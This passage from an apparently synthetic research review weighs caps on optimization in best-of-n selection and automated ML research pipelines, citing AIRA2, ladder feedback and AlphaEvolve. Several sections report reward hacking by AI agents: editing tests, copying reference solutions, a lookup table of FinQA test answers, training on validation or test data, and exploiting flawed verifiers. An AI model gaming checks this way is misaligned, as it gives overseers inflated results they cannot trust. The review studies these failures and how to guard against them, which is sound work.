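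Khalaf and colleagues state that the four shapes are the only ones possible for any bounded true value, which is too broad. The claim holds if r(u) changes direction at most once, but it fails for a proxy with exploits near the top and a few real breakthroughs above them. Suppose true value is 0 for answers below the median proxy score, 1 from the median to the 95th percentile, 0 from there to the 99.9th percentile, and 1 above that. Expected true value is then 0.76 with four candidates, 0.09 with 80 and 0.63 with 1,000. Beyond about 1,400 candidates, an uncapped laboratory overtakes a rival that stopped at four. A measured decline therefore doesn't prove that further search is useless, although a laboratory would need good reason to expect breakthroughs that score above the exploits.

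When the proxies were trained reward models, the curves of true value against n took several shapes. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies of 44 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on between 10,000 and 80,000 comparisons made by a gold model. In half of the training sets, they flipped a quarter of the labels at random. Each proxy then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Many curves rose and then fell, more clearly when the labels were noisy or the training set was small. With some proxies, true value fell from the start, so a laboratory would have done best to pick an answer at random. With others, it stayed flat or fell at small and medium n and then rose at large n, so a moderate cap on n would have been the wrong choice.

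These reversals come from errors that get worse or more common among the highest scores, so a laboratory that knew only the overall correlation between its proxy and the gold score couldn't have predicted them.

### Softened selection

One can also weaken the preference for the top scorer instead of drawing fewer answers. Softened best-of-n draws n answers and picks each one with probability proportional to e^(λu). At λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches always picking the top scorer. At λ = 5, an answer at the top is about 12 times as likely to be picked as one at the median. This is a form of randomized selection without a sharp threshold.

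HedgeTune, an algorithm from Khalaf and colleagues, finds the best n or λ. It takes a sample of answers that have both proxy and gold scores, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the selection strength at which the slope of the expected gold score is zero. For softened selection, this is the λ at which proxy and gold scores are uncorrelated among the answers likely to be chosen. Among those answers, a higher proxy score tends to mean a better answer below that λ and a worse one above it.

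To test the method, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and deliberately corrupted the proxy so that, among the top-scoring summaries, the proxy score fell as true value rose. When the corruption affected only the top 5 percent and there were about 50 or more candidates, the tuned version did about 10 percent better than plain best-of-n. They measured performance by the chance that the chosen summary beat a random one by at least 10 percent, not by average quality.

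That comparison holds n fixed, which favors softened selection, because a laboratory worried about large n could use a smaller n instead. In the runs with trained proxies, softened selection reached the same peak as plain best-of-n, then stayed almost level as n grew. So it did no better than plain best-of-n with a well-chosen cap on n, and it needed more answers to reach the same peak. It is useful mainly to a laboratory that has to generate many candidates anyway.

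Softening also has a price when the proxy is good. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, derive upper limits on regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true value. As the number of candidates grows without bound, these approach

plain best-of-n: E_max · (√C_p + √C_t)

softened best-of-n: E_λ · (√C_p + √C_t) + (ln C_t)/λ.

Here E_max is the proxy's largest error on any answer, and E_λ is an average error weighted toward large errors. C_t is one divided by the probability that the model produces an answer with the highest true value, and C_p is the same for the highest proxy score. Softening replaces the largest error with this weighted average, but adds the term (ln C_t)/λ. With a perfect proxy, both error terms are zero and only (ln C_t)/λ remains.

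These are very loose upper limits on regret, not estimates of it. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the model produces a best answer once in 1,000 attempts by either measure, the limit for plain best-of-n is uninformative unless the proxy's largest error is below 0.016. Aminian and colleagues also ran an experiment with a small language model, using prompts from a safety test set and another language model as the judge of true value. With the weaker of two reward models, plain best-of-n got worse at large n, and softening reduced the decline. This agrees with the theory on when softening helps, but a laboratory could not get a value of λ to use from either the theory or the experiment.

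### Correcting the score instead

Yu and colleagues' penalty for unfamiliar answers, introduced in the previous section, changes the proxy without narrowing the search. They tested it on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, sampling up to 512 answers per question. The gold score came from the answer keys of three benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the number of candidates that worked best and at 512.

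| Benchmark | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

A laboratory that used the reward model alone and capped its search at the best number of candidates would have gained about 8, 3 and 16 percentage points over a rival that always drew 512. These are some of the clearest measurements of the benefit of a cap. But the capped laboratory would still have lost to a rival that added the penalty to the reward model. At its best number of candidates, that method led by 3.3 points on GSM8K and by about one point on the other two benchmarks. The paper's headline improvement of 15.5 percent on GSM8K is larger because it compares the new method with plain best-of-n at 512 candidates. Against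 plain best-of-n at its best number of candidates, the improvement is 4.2 percent.

On the two harder benchmarks, the penalty worked better without the reward model. The reward model had learned to give long, elaborate answers high scores, and on problems beyond its competence this affected its rankings more than correctness did. In one example from GSM8K, the penalty moved a wordy wrong answer from near the top of the reward model's ranking to 996th out of 1,000. Part of the gain may come simply from formatting, since the penalty also favours answers in the format the question asks for.

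The penalty can be trained on the model's own answers to typical questions, without gold scores, but choosing its weight requires them. On GSM8K with 512 answers, a weight of 0.8 kept accuracy at 81.0 percent, while a weight of 0.2 left it at 72.5 percent, barely above the 71.2 percent reached with the reward model alone in that run. Yu and colleagues also report that an earlier method, which keeps the whole selection close to the model's ordinary output, avoids the decline but seldom beats plain best-of-n at its best n. A cautious rule can thus protect a laboratory from choosing n badly without giving it an advantage over a rival that chose n well.

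### Tests that pass wrong answers

Programmers can often replace the reward model with tests, which a program either passes or fails. A pipeline then generates programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied what happens when the tests are incomplete. They selected programs using the original tests from HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, and used much larger test suites for the same tasks as the gold score. One incorrect program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

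However many times a pipeline resamples against such tests, its accuracy cannot exceed the share of passing programs that are correct. If 80 percent of a weak model's passing programs are correct, resampling that model can never match a stronger model that is correct 85 percent of the time on its first attempt. Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of weaker models' passing programs were wrong. Several of these models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, even with unlimited attempts.

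A ceiling alone doesn't justify stopping early, because extra attempts might do no harm, so Stroebl and colleagues added a penalty for wrong programs. A correct program scores 1, a wrong program that passes the tests loses c, and finding no passing program scores 0. An extra attempt is worthwhile only if more than c/(1 + c) of the passing programs it adds are correct, which is 80 percent at c = 4. The first attempts mostly solve easy tasks, where passing programs are usually correct, and later attempts go to the remaining hard tasks, where passing programs are more likely to be wrong. At c = 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, and at a high enough penalty it was zero.

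The best number of attempts was often below ten, but it depends heavily on c. At c = 0, an extra attempt can never reduce the score, so any cap gives up value. For some model families the share of wrong programs grew slowly, and the best number was much higher, especially when c was low. Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate c for any real use. It is roughly the cost of the check for a laboratory that checks every result before building on it, but could be far above 4 for one that deploys the code unread. If the checker never accepts a wrong answer, as with software that verifies formal proofs, there is no ceiling and therefore no case for a cap.

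All of those models date from 2024 or earlier. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) provides a partial check with recent ones. At each step of a task, an agent proposes N possible actions and a second model, Kimi-K3 or DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, selects one. The selector might favor shortcuts, such as editing the tests or copying the reference solution. A judge found such cheating in 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, or 0.7 percent. Nine cases occurred at N = 4 and four at N = 8, so cheating did not become more common with stronger selection. Selection also raised the success rate, almost entirely through legitimate solutions, so a laboratory that declined to use it would have solved fewer tasks legitimately.

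However, this result is consistent with the earlier one. The judge counted only deliberate shortcuts, not genuine attempts that passed weak tests but were wrong, which is the error Stroebl and colleagues measured. The selector also chose without seeing the final test result, which is the score an exploit would inflate. And N stayed small, so rare shortcuts were unlikely to appear. The selector did choose a shortcut in one task, which suggests that recent models are not immune to the problem.

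### Finding the best number

In each of these experiments, the best n was known only because the experimenters had gold scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how hard it would be to guess. Suppose the proxy scores of correct answers are normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers are normal with mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. A second candidate helps if μ_c > μ_w. Further search eventually hurts if σ_w > σ_c, because the highest scores then belong to wrong answers. The best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

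n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

The formula only approximates the optimum, but it shows how sensitive the turning point is to the difference between the two standard deviations. If the means differ by 1, with σ_c = 0.9 and σ_w = 1.2, the turning point is about 260 candidates. A laboratory that estimated the standard deviations from 50 correct and 50 wrong answers would have a standard error of about 0.15 on their difference. If it overestimated the difference by one standard error, it would put the turning point at 12 candidates. If it underestimated the difference by the same amount, it would put the turning point at more than four billion. Two laboratories that made these opposite errors would therefore set different limits, one a strict cap and the other none, even with the same proxy and the same amount of checking.

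HedgeTune does not assume that scores are normally distributed, but it still lacks data where it matters, because a small random sample includes few of the high-scoring candidates that determine the result of a large search. Khalaf and colleagues suggest using a more expensive reward model or a language model as the judge for this one-time calibration. This is practical, but the calibration then depends on a second proxy, which may share some of the first one's flaws.

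A more direct approach is to run searches of several sizes and check only the winners. A laboratory would need to check about 290 winners at each size to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 70 percent, at the 5 percent significance level. With an answer key, these checks take almost no effort. In a research pipeline, one check may be a training run that lasts weeks, so the laboratory could easily finish the project before it learned where the cap should have been.

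Research pipelines also differ from best-of-n because later rounds build on the chosen output, so a mistake can carry over into them. In nearly all of these experiments, the chosen answer is short and nothing builds on it, so a wrong answer affects only that question.

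## Experiments with automated research agents

In 2026, several groups ran whole research pipelines and varied how long the agents searched, how the pipeline scored their work, or how much of the score the agents saw. None compared a laboratory that limits optimization with one that doesn't, but their results are the closest available substitute.

### More search under good and bad scoring

The most informative results come from AIRA2, the Meta system whose selection lottery came up earlier. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested it on 30 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive model for a dataset. AIRA2 runs one agent on each of up to eight graphics processors (GPUs), and the agents improve programs from a shared pool. AIRA2's score is the percentile rank its final program would have had among the human entrants, from 0 for last place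 to 100 for first. Each configuration ran three times on every competition.

The system scores candidates by a procedure called hidden consistent evaluation. It splits the labelled data before the search begins and keeps the same split for the whole run. The agents train their models on 80 percent of the data. The system uses another 10 percent to score candidates during the search, and the last 10 percent only to choose the final submission. The agents never see the labels in either of these smaller sets. A separate program scores each submission and returns a number. The percentile rank comes from the competition's own test data, which the search does not use.

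For comparison, Hambardzumyan and colleagues also ran a version in which the agents reported their own scores, as in earlier systems. Each agent chose how to split the data and wrote its own evaluation code. The table gives mean percentile ranks with standard errors.

| Configuration | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GPUs, hidden evaluation | 59.9 ± 3.6 | 71.8 ± 3.5 | 76.0 ± 3.4 |
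| 4 GPUs, hidden evaluation | 56.9 ± 3.6 | 71.2 ± 3.4 | 76.5 ± 3.4 |
| 1 GPU, hidden evaluation | 41.3 ± 3.9 | 56.8 ± 3.8 | 63.5 ± 3.8 |
| 8 GPUs, self-reported scores | 43.4 ± 3.8 | 56.8 ± 4.2 | 56.3 ± 4.3 |

With hidden evaluation, running far fewer experiments lowered scores. Runs with one GPU finished 15.0 points behind runs with eight after 24 hours, and 12.5 points behind after 72. The standard error of each difference is about 5 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, cutting the number of GPUs from eight to four made no measurable difference, which is roughly what the normal model predicts for a mild cap.

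With self-reported scores, the system improved by 13 points between hour 3 and hour 24 of the search, but had not improved further by hour 72. A laboratory using this scoring procedure could therefore have stopped after a day without giving up any improvement, but not after three hours.

Hidden evaluation improved results about as much as adding seven GPUs. One GPU with hidden evaluation tied with eight GPUs without it after 24 hours and was 7.2 points ahead after 72 hours, although the standard error of that lead is 5.7 points. Hidden evaluation withholds a fifth of the labelled data from training, but this didn't seem to hurt performance. After three hours, the eight-GPU system was already 16 points better with hidden evaluation than without it.

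One result favours the larger search but does not show in the averages. After 24 hours, 31 percent of runs with eight GPUs and self-reported scores had won a gold medal, compared with 20 percent of runs with one GPU and hidden evaluation. After 72 hours the figures were 33 and 24 percent. The larger search apparently produced more very good results and more very bad ones. Both differences in medal rate are under two standard errors and might be due to chance. If they are real, a laboratory judged by its best results would lose more by limiting its search than the average ranks suggest.

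### Why a GPU count is only a stand-in

A system with a candidate cap could keep its full computing power and use the freed capacity for repeated scoring or longer training. The one-GPU system could not, because it had only an eighth of the computing power. The number of candidates per GPU also varied, because some competitions need minutes of training and others need hours. The 15-point gap therefore probably overestimates how much a cap with the same number of experiments would reduce performance.

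Comparing the two systems at equal total computing time helps to separate the effect of running more experiments from the effect of having more GPUs. After 24 GPU-hours, which take eight GPUs three hours and one GPU a day, the eight-GPU system had a percentile rank of 59.9 and the one-GPU system 56.8, a gap of 3.1 points. Most of the one-GPU system's disadvantage after a day therefore came from having done less computing in total. The gap at equal computing time later widened to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute this to variety, since parallel agents can try different changes to the same program at once.

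They also fitted a formula to the results for one, two, four and eight GPUs. With N GPUs and t hours, the predicted percentile rank is

P = 100 · g/(g + 1), where g = 0.973 · log(2.631t + 1) · log(4.854N + 1).

With base-10 logarithms, this formula comes close to the values in the table. It implies that eight GPUs need a little over four hours to reach the level that one GPU reaches in 72 hours. A severe limit can therefore delay a laboratory by days as well as lower its rank. The formula can't detect overoptimization, because its form guarantees that performance rises towards 100 as the search grows.

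### Noise, memorization and outside answers

Earlier work had found that research agents choose poorly among their own results. Toledo and colleagues (2025), whose system preceded AIRA2, calculated the effect of submitting the program with the best test score from each run instead of the one with the best validation score. According to Hambardzumyan and colleagues, this would have raised the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. No laboratory could select programs this way in practice, because the test score is what it is trying to predict. The figure also slightly overstates the loss, because the best test score in a run is usually due partly to chance.

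In these earlier systems, performance on test data sometimes declined as the search went on. Researchers attributed this to overfitting, in which the agents gradually fitted their programs to peculiarities of the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute it to noise in the scoring instead. When agents keep changing how they split the data, a mediocre program can score well on a favorable split and stay at the top of the ranking. Bugs in an agent's evaluation code also sometimes produced a perfect score, which no correctly scored program could beat.

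To test whether the agents were overfitting to the data that guided the search, the researchers looked at how AIRA2 chose its final program. With overfitting, choosing by that data should have worked worse as the run went on, but test performance kept rising. It also made little difference whether the system chose by the search data or by the 10 percent it had kept aside. The gap between the program it chose and the one with the best test score was about 4 percentile points after 24 hours and slightly less after 72 hours.

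This is good evidence that agents did not overfit under hidden evaluation. It is weaker evidence about the earlier decline, because hidden evaluation both fixed the data split and hid the answers. Memorization may have contributed when the answers were visible. A bug that yields a perfect score is also an exploit in the sense used here, and a larger search is more likely to find one. Still, it is fairly clear that a laboratory has no reason to stop the search early when consistent scoring removes the decline. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that real overfitting could appear once agents have much more computing power.

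Hidden evaluation also did not stop agents from finding the answers elsewhere. The same team ran AIRA2 on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 tasks taken from recent machine-learning research, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. When the team read the code, it found problems in five of the 11. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the original dataset and built a lookup table of the test answers. It got a perfect score, while the best published score was 0.78. On another task it had trained on the test data, and on the remaining three it had used pretrained models that may have seen the test questions or had already learned a very similar task.

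A laboratory that discarded the five doubtful results would report six records, while a less careful rival would report 11. It would lose standing, but the discarded results probably had little value. This problem has little to do with the number of GPUs or with noise, since a single agent with internet access can find a public answer file on its first attempt.

### Telling the agent less

AIRA2's agents saw the exact score of every program they submitted. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested whether agents need that much information. They had Claude Opus agents develop models for eight datasets, which included census records, photographs and text. Some agents received the full validation score after each attempt. The others received one bit, through what is called a ladder mechanism:

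1. The agent trains a model and submits it.
2. A separate program scores the model on validation data and compares the score with the best so far.
3. If the new model is better, it becomes the best so far and the agent hears "improved". Otherwise the agent hears "not improved".

The idea comes from a leaderboard that Blum and Hardt designed in 2015, which returned a rounded score instead of a single bit.

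On held-out data, the agents with one-bit feedback matched or slightly outperformed the agents with full scores on all eight datasets. Each condition had only three runs per dataset, so the experiments could have missed a small loss. Bertran and colleagues think the size of the improvement mattered little because the agents were mostly choosing between different strategies, whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer. Karpathy's overnight loop also needs only this bit to decide whether to keep an edit, and the exact score can at most help the agent choose what to try next.

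The ladder limits information rather than the number of candidates, so it saves no computing time. It does give the laboratory a guarantee about how misleading the validation score can be.

To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose the agent may submit at most T models and the search stops after a fixed number of improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement. By the time of the j-th improvement, everything the agent has learned from the validation data is contained in the positions of the improvements so far. The number of possible arrangements is

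N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1),

the number of ways to place the other j − 1 improvements among the remaining T − 1 submissions. For each arrangement, the agent's training data and random choices determine which model it would submit, without any further reference to the validation data. A standard inequality (Hoeffding's) limits how far the validation error of one such model can stray from its true error. Applying it to all N_j models at once gives a maximum discrepancy of

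ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) ),

where n is the number of validation examples and δ_j is the probability of failure that the laboratory accepts for the j-th improvement.

Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples and an overall failure probability of 5 percent, the bound is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. Allowing 1,000 submissions with the same seven improvements would raise the bound at the seventh to only 6.4 points. If the agent instead saw the exact accuracy of each of 50 models, the same counting method would give a bound of about 21 points. One-bit feedback therefore allows a much larger search for the same guarantee, as long as there are few improvements.

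For classification tasks, a sharper version of the inequality lowered the bounds to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points and stayed within the bounds. Anthropic's automated researchers used the trick of submitting both possible answers and comparing the results. The ladder does not entirely block this, but 50 one-bit replies can reveal at most 50 of 5,000 yes-or-no answers.

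The guarantee covers only luck and memorization. If a metric rewards the wrong behaviour, it will usually do so on new data as well, and the validation score will then accurately predict later scores even though the result is worthless. A laboratory also has to fix both budgets before the search starts, so the guarantee still depends on a cap, though possibly a generous one.

It is also unclear how much the ladder helped in this experiment, because the agents with full scores didn't overfit either. Their validation and held-out results stayed close together on all eight datasets. The validation sets were large, the instructions were neutral and no agent could open the validation files. The experiment therefore shows that one-bit feedback reduces performance very little under these favorable conditions, but not how much harm the ladder prevents under worse ones.

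### When agents can see the test

In a separate stress test, Bertran and colleagues told the agents to maximize validation performance at all costs and gave them direct access to the validation examples. For some tasks, they also used smaller validation sets or added wrong labels. They examined 102 checkpoints where an agent had set a new best score, and at 38 of them the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the held-out result. The agents had generally trained their models on the validation examples.

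Those 38 cases show how important it is to keep validation data away from agents. An agent that received only the ladder's feedback could not have trained on the validation examples, because it would not have had them. The cases are not evidence about whether one-bit feedback fails, since no agent in the stress test used the ladder.

The same study offers a way to check winners without limiting the search. One agent reads the record of a run and summarizes the winning strategy in a short prompt. A second agent tries to reproduce the result using that prompt and the training data, without the validation data. An expert reader should need only a few words to understand a good general strategy, but a prompt that short should not be able to hold thousands of memorized answers. In the stress test, prompts of at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words) failed to reproduce any of the 38 overfitted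 results and also failed for 6 of the other 64. In ordinary runs, prompts of only 32 tokens reproduced 38 of 41 results to within 5 percent.

This check would add only one or a few training runs per winner to a search of hundreds, so a laboratory might prefer it to a cap. However, some exploits are easy to describe. For example, an instruction to skip a slow calculation that the metric doesn't verify fits into 32 tokens and would probably reproduce perfectly.

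A stricter feedback limit did reduce performance. In another version of AIRA2, eight agents worked without access to earlier programs or their scores, and the system used the scores only to choose the final submission. This version reached percentile ranks of 64.0 after 24 hours and 65.2 after 72, compared with 71.8 and 76.0 for the full system. The differences are 7.8 and 10.8 points, with standard errors of about 5. Part of the loss must come from withholding the earlier programs rather than their scores. Tripling the search time added only 1.2 points, so independent attempts reached diminishing returns much sooner than attempts that built on one another.

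### Discarding weak ideas

Xu, Zou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Blind Variation, Selective Retention* that a laboratory that wants to score fewer candidates should discard the ideas that look worst, because this is easier than identifying the best. Ideas are easier to tell apart when they differ greatly in value, and the best idea often has a close competitor. They prove that comparing a kept idea with a discarded one is more accurate than comparing the best idea with the runner-up if the first pair differs more in value. This follows almost directly from the assumption that larger differences are easier to see, so the experiments matter more than the proof.

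Xu and colleagues trained a language model as a screener. It reads a task and a proposed program and gives the proposal a score s. The training data consisted of 40,733 earlier proposals for 12 scientific tasks, together with the results of running them. For each proposal i in the top 5 percent and each proposal j from a sample of the rest, training reduced

log(1 + e^(−(s_i − s_j))).

The training penalizes the screener for ranking an ordinary proposal above an excellent one, but not for misranking ordinary proposals among themselves. On 5,783 new proposals for the same tasks, the screener could discard half and still keep 82 percent of the top 5 percent by measured performance. Random discarding would have kept 50 percent. The screener also outperformed language models without special training and the same model trained to predict each result as a number.

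Under the normal model, a correlation of about 0.41 between the screener's score and the measured result would be enough to keep 82 percent of the best proposals while discarding half of all proposals. If a laboratory instead used the same screener to select only the 5 percent of proposals it scored highest, that group would contain only about 19 percent of the truly best proposals. A screener can therefore be quite good at removing the bottom half even when it is nearly useless for choosing the best proposal.

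Xu and colleagues added discarding to SimpleTES, an existing search system that runs proposals and builds on the results, rather than testing it as a replacement for choosing the top scorer. The new version ran only the better half of its proposals, and both versions were judged by the best score they found. Xu and colleagues also changed how the system generated ideas, giving the model a deliberately vague description of the task to stop it from falling back on familiar approaches. The new version achieved higher final scores on all five tasks and matched the original system's final scores after running fewer proposals. For example, the score rose from 0.629 to 0.679 in anomaly detection and from 0.906 to 0.918 in a gene-expression task.

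When Xu and colleagues tested the screener and the vaguer descriptions separately on two tasks, each improved the final score. In the gene-expression task, the screener mostly saved time, and the vaguer descriptions mostly raised the score. Across all 12 tasks, the top 1 percent of proposals from vague descriptions averaged 0.571 in performance, compared with 0.524 for full descriptions. The standard errors are about 0.04, so this gain is uncertain. More varied ideas would particularly help a capped laboratory, because a small batch benefits more from avoiding near-duplicates.

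The savings are smaller once the training data are included. If a laboratory has to run 40,733 proposals just to train the screener, it makes up for those runs only after generating more than 81,000 further proposals and discarding half. The method suits a laboratory that already has thousands of results for its task. Under the normal model, even discarding half of a large batch at random loses very little, so a screener can't prevent much loss. A screener is more valuable if a few proposals are worth far more than the rest.

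A bigger drawback is that the screener learns from the proxy score. If exploits made up part of the top 5 percent in its training data, it would learn to keep them. A random cap halves the number of exploits that reach the final selection, while this screener might let through four fifths of them. Discarding weak ideas reduces the loss from scoring fewer candidates, but it also removes much of the protection that a cap is meant to provide.

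### Stopping early

The simplest way to limit optimization is to stop the search sooner. In the Quran experiment described earlier, comparing Codex with Claude Code doesn't separate the effect of persistence from that of ability. Comparing runs of the same agent is more useful, although Askarbekuly and colleagues ran each agent only three times in the study with a hidden test.

| Run | Experiments | Error on visible data | Error on hidden data (main part) |
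|---|---|---|---|
| Codex 1 | 20 | 0.008 | 0.087 |
| Codex 2 | 8 | 0.045 | 0.088 |
| Codex 3 | 22 | 0.008 | 0.079 |
| Claude Code 1 | 12 | 0.044 | 0.080 |
| Claude Code 2 | 7 | 0.098 | 0.153 |
| Claude Code 3 | 8 | 0.066 | 0.131 |

The Codex run that stopped after eight experiments did almost as well on hidden data as the two that ran for 20 or more. The longer runs cut the visible error by more than 80 percent but the hidden error by only 1 to 10 percent. Outsiders judging by the visible data would have thought stopping at eight was a serious mistake. Claude Code's longest run, by contrast, was clearly its best on hidden data, and with 12 experiments it equalled the best Codex run, which had used 22.

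The short Codex run was also the one that mistook a recording for a recitation, which added 0.5 to its total error. The hidden test had only two recordings of this kind, so a single mistake dominated the total, and it is impossible to tell whether a longer search would have prevented it. It is also impossible to establish from the study why the memorized answers disappeared once there was a hidden test, because Askarbekuly and colleagues changed four features of the setup at once.

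Even the agents that stopped early did better than the program they were meant to replace, which developers had worked on intermittently for months. The program's error on the main part of the hidden test was 0.26, compared with 0.153 for the weakest Claude Code run. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the developers had not designed the program for this metric. Still, a laboratory that caps its automated research may keep a large lead over one that doesn't automate.

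A larger study, *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), gives a better estimate of how much improvement is lost by stopping early. It ran six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, with three runs per task and 100 experiments per run. All six used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, so only their search strategies differed. Every agent had the same budget, so the study did not vary a cap directly, but it recorded the share of each agent's final improvement in validation score that came in the second half of the run.

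That share ranged from 11 to 32 percent and averaged 21 percent, so a cap of 50 experiments would have lost about a fifth of the improvement. Under the normal model with independent candidates, going from 100 candidates to 50 loses 10 percent. The measured loss is larger, probably because later experiments build on what earlier ones found. Since these figures describe validation scores, the loss in true value could be smaller.

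The two highest-scoring agents used different search strategies but performed almost equally well. Karpathy's autoresearch achieved an average improvement of 0.192 on the test data, where 1 would be the full distance between the worst and best possible results. The AI Scientist v2, which develops several branches of a search tree, achieved 0.193. The other four agents scored between 0.132 and 0.178. Keeping several promising candidates, instead of always building on the current best, therefore didn't have to reduce performance. This is encouraging for randomized selection during the search, but the experiments didn't test randomizing the final selection, because every run submitted the candidate with the best validation score.

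Zou and colleagues also measured the gap between validation and test improvement. The average gap was 0.025 for The AI Scientist v2, 0.033 for autoresearch and 0.045 for OpenEvolve, an evolutionary system. This was about an eighth of the average test improvement for The AI Scientist v2 and three tenths for OpenEvolve. The size of the gap had no statistically significant relationship with final performance. Zou and colleagues reported the size of the gap but not its direction, and they counted any result worse than the starting program as zero, so their figures could hide some cases in which a long search did harm.

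An agent can stall because its method no longer finds improvements, even when the problem still has room for them, so a laboratory that stopped at that point would give up some of the harder gains. Zou and colleagues built an agent that starts as autoresearch does and switches to exploring several branches once the score stalls. Its average improvement of 0.208 was the highest of the seven agents, though by a small margin. Autoresearch itself ranked first on tasks where small edits often helped and sixth on tasks where they rarely did.

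### Cheap limits and costly ones

In these experiments, the strictness of a limit mattered as much as its type. Limits hurt results little when they withheld something the search barely used, such as the exact size of an improvement or four of its eight GPUs. They hurt results much more when they removed most of the experiments or made every attempt start from scratch.

The AIRA2 results also suggest that a cap and good scoring are partly substitutes. When agents reported their own scores, stopping after a day sacrificed no performance, but hidden evaluation would have gained 15 points by then with the same GPUs. Once the scoring was sound, extra search became valuable and a severe cap hurt performance. A laboratory that can fix its scoring should do that first, without waiting for its rivals, because the fix makes it more competitive. A cap makes more sense where nobody knows how to fix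 the scoring, or where checking the winners takes so long that the laboratory can't tell whether the scoring is sound.

These groups did not test two of the more promising limits. None had a system choose its final result at random from the best candidates, and none gave a capped system the same computing budget as its rival and let it use the savings for repeated scoring or human review. In theory, a cap does best under a noisy proxy when the savings are used this way.

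In AIRA2, the gap between one GPU and eight also shrank over time, from 18.6 points after three hours to 15.0 after 24 and 12.5 after 72. This conflicts somewhat with the theory, which predicts that a capped laboratory falls further and further behind if gains add up from round to round. The likely reason is that a Kaggle competition is a fixed problem with a limit on performance, so the leader slows down as it approaches that limit. On such a problem, a capped laboratory can partly catch up by searching for longer. It would have less chance of catching up in research where each result opens new problems, because its rival would already have moved on to them.

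## Reports from laboratories and public leaderboards

Most of the experiments described so far were designed to measure search itself. Laboratories also run research pipelines because they want the results, and some have published how the search went and how well the winning candidates held up. How much a limit would hurt these laboratories depends mainly on how easily a bad candidate can get a good score. Bad candidates hardly ever score well in some parts of mathematics, but they are a constant worry in research on AI behavior. On public leaderboards, a high score is valuable regardless of what it measures.

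### Nearly exact scores

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, searches for computer programs. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is code that runs and scores each candidate. A language model rewrites some of the better programs, the evaluator scores the new versions, and the best join the pool of programs available for further rewriting. Only programs that work correctly can join, according to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), and the system keeps some variety in the pool as well as high scores. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) lists data-center scheduling, circuit simplification and more efficient training of language models among AlphaEvolve's uses.

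In mathematics, the evaluator can often compute exactly what the researcher wants. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) gives circle packing as an example. A candidate program outputs positions for the centers, and the evaluator rejects malformed answers and computes the radius. A higher score means a better packing, so proxy accuracy is close to 1.

Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems of this kind. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on it in several cases and fell short in others. If one candidate in 2,000 set a new record, a laboratory that stopped at 200 candidates would have about a 10 percent chance of finding one, while a rival would have a 63 percent chance with 2,000 candidates and a 99 percent chance with 10,000. The same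 arithmetic made a rare exploit almost inevitable in a long search, but here the evaluator is exact, so a cap would give up real discoveries while preventing almost no mistakes.

Part of the competitive cost of limiting optimization would be delay. Georgiev and colleagues ran one problem, an autocorrelation inequality, using 2 to 20 parallel threads. Runs with 20 threads beat the best published bound much sooner but made more calls to the language model in total, so a laboratory limited to two threads would have beaten the bound later and spent less.

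A stronger language model can also partly make up for fewer candidates. On the same problem, a cheap model needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one, and on a harder problem it never found the most elaborate constructions. The expensive model cost roughly 15 times as much per input token and 30 times as much per output token, so a laboratory with a cap on candidates would pay a lot to halve the number it needs.

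It isn't obvious what a cap should count, either. For most of these problems, each candidate program was itself a search procedure. It could examine millions of constructions in a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and it received the score of the best one it found. A laboratory that stopped after 100 programs might still have selected from hundreds of millions of constructions. If the evaluator had a flaw, each of those constructions would have been a chance to run into it.

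### When the checker verifies the wrong thing

Even an exact score measures only what the evaluator computes. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of verifier critical, and AlphaEvolve exploited flawed ones. For example, an evaluator might test an inequality at 1,000 points and pass a function that violates it between them. More search makes finding such a function more likely, so capping the search would offer some protection. But the laboratory could instead recheck the winning function with a stricter method, which takes one extra calculation and doesn't limit the search.

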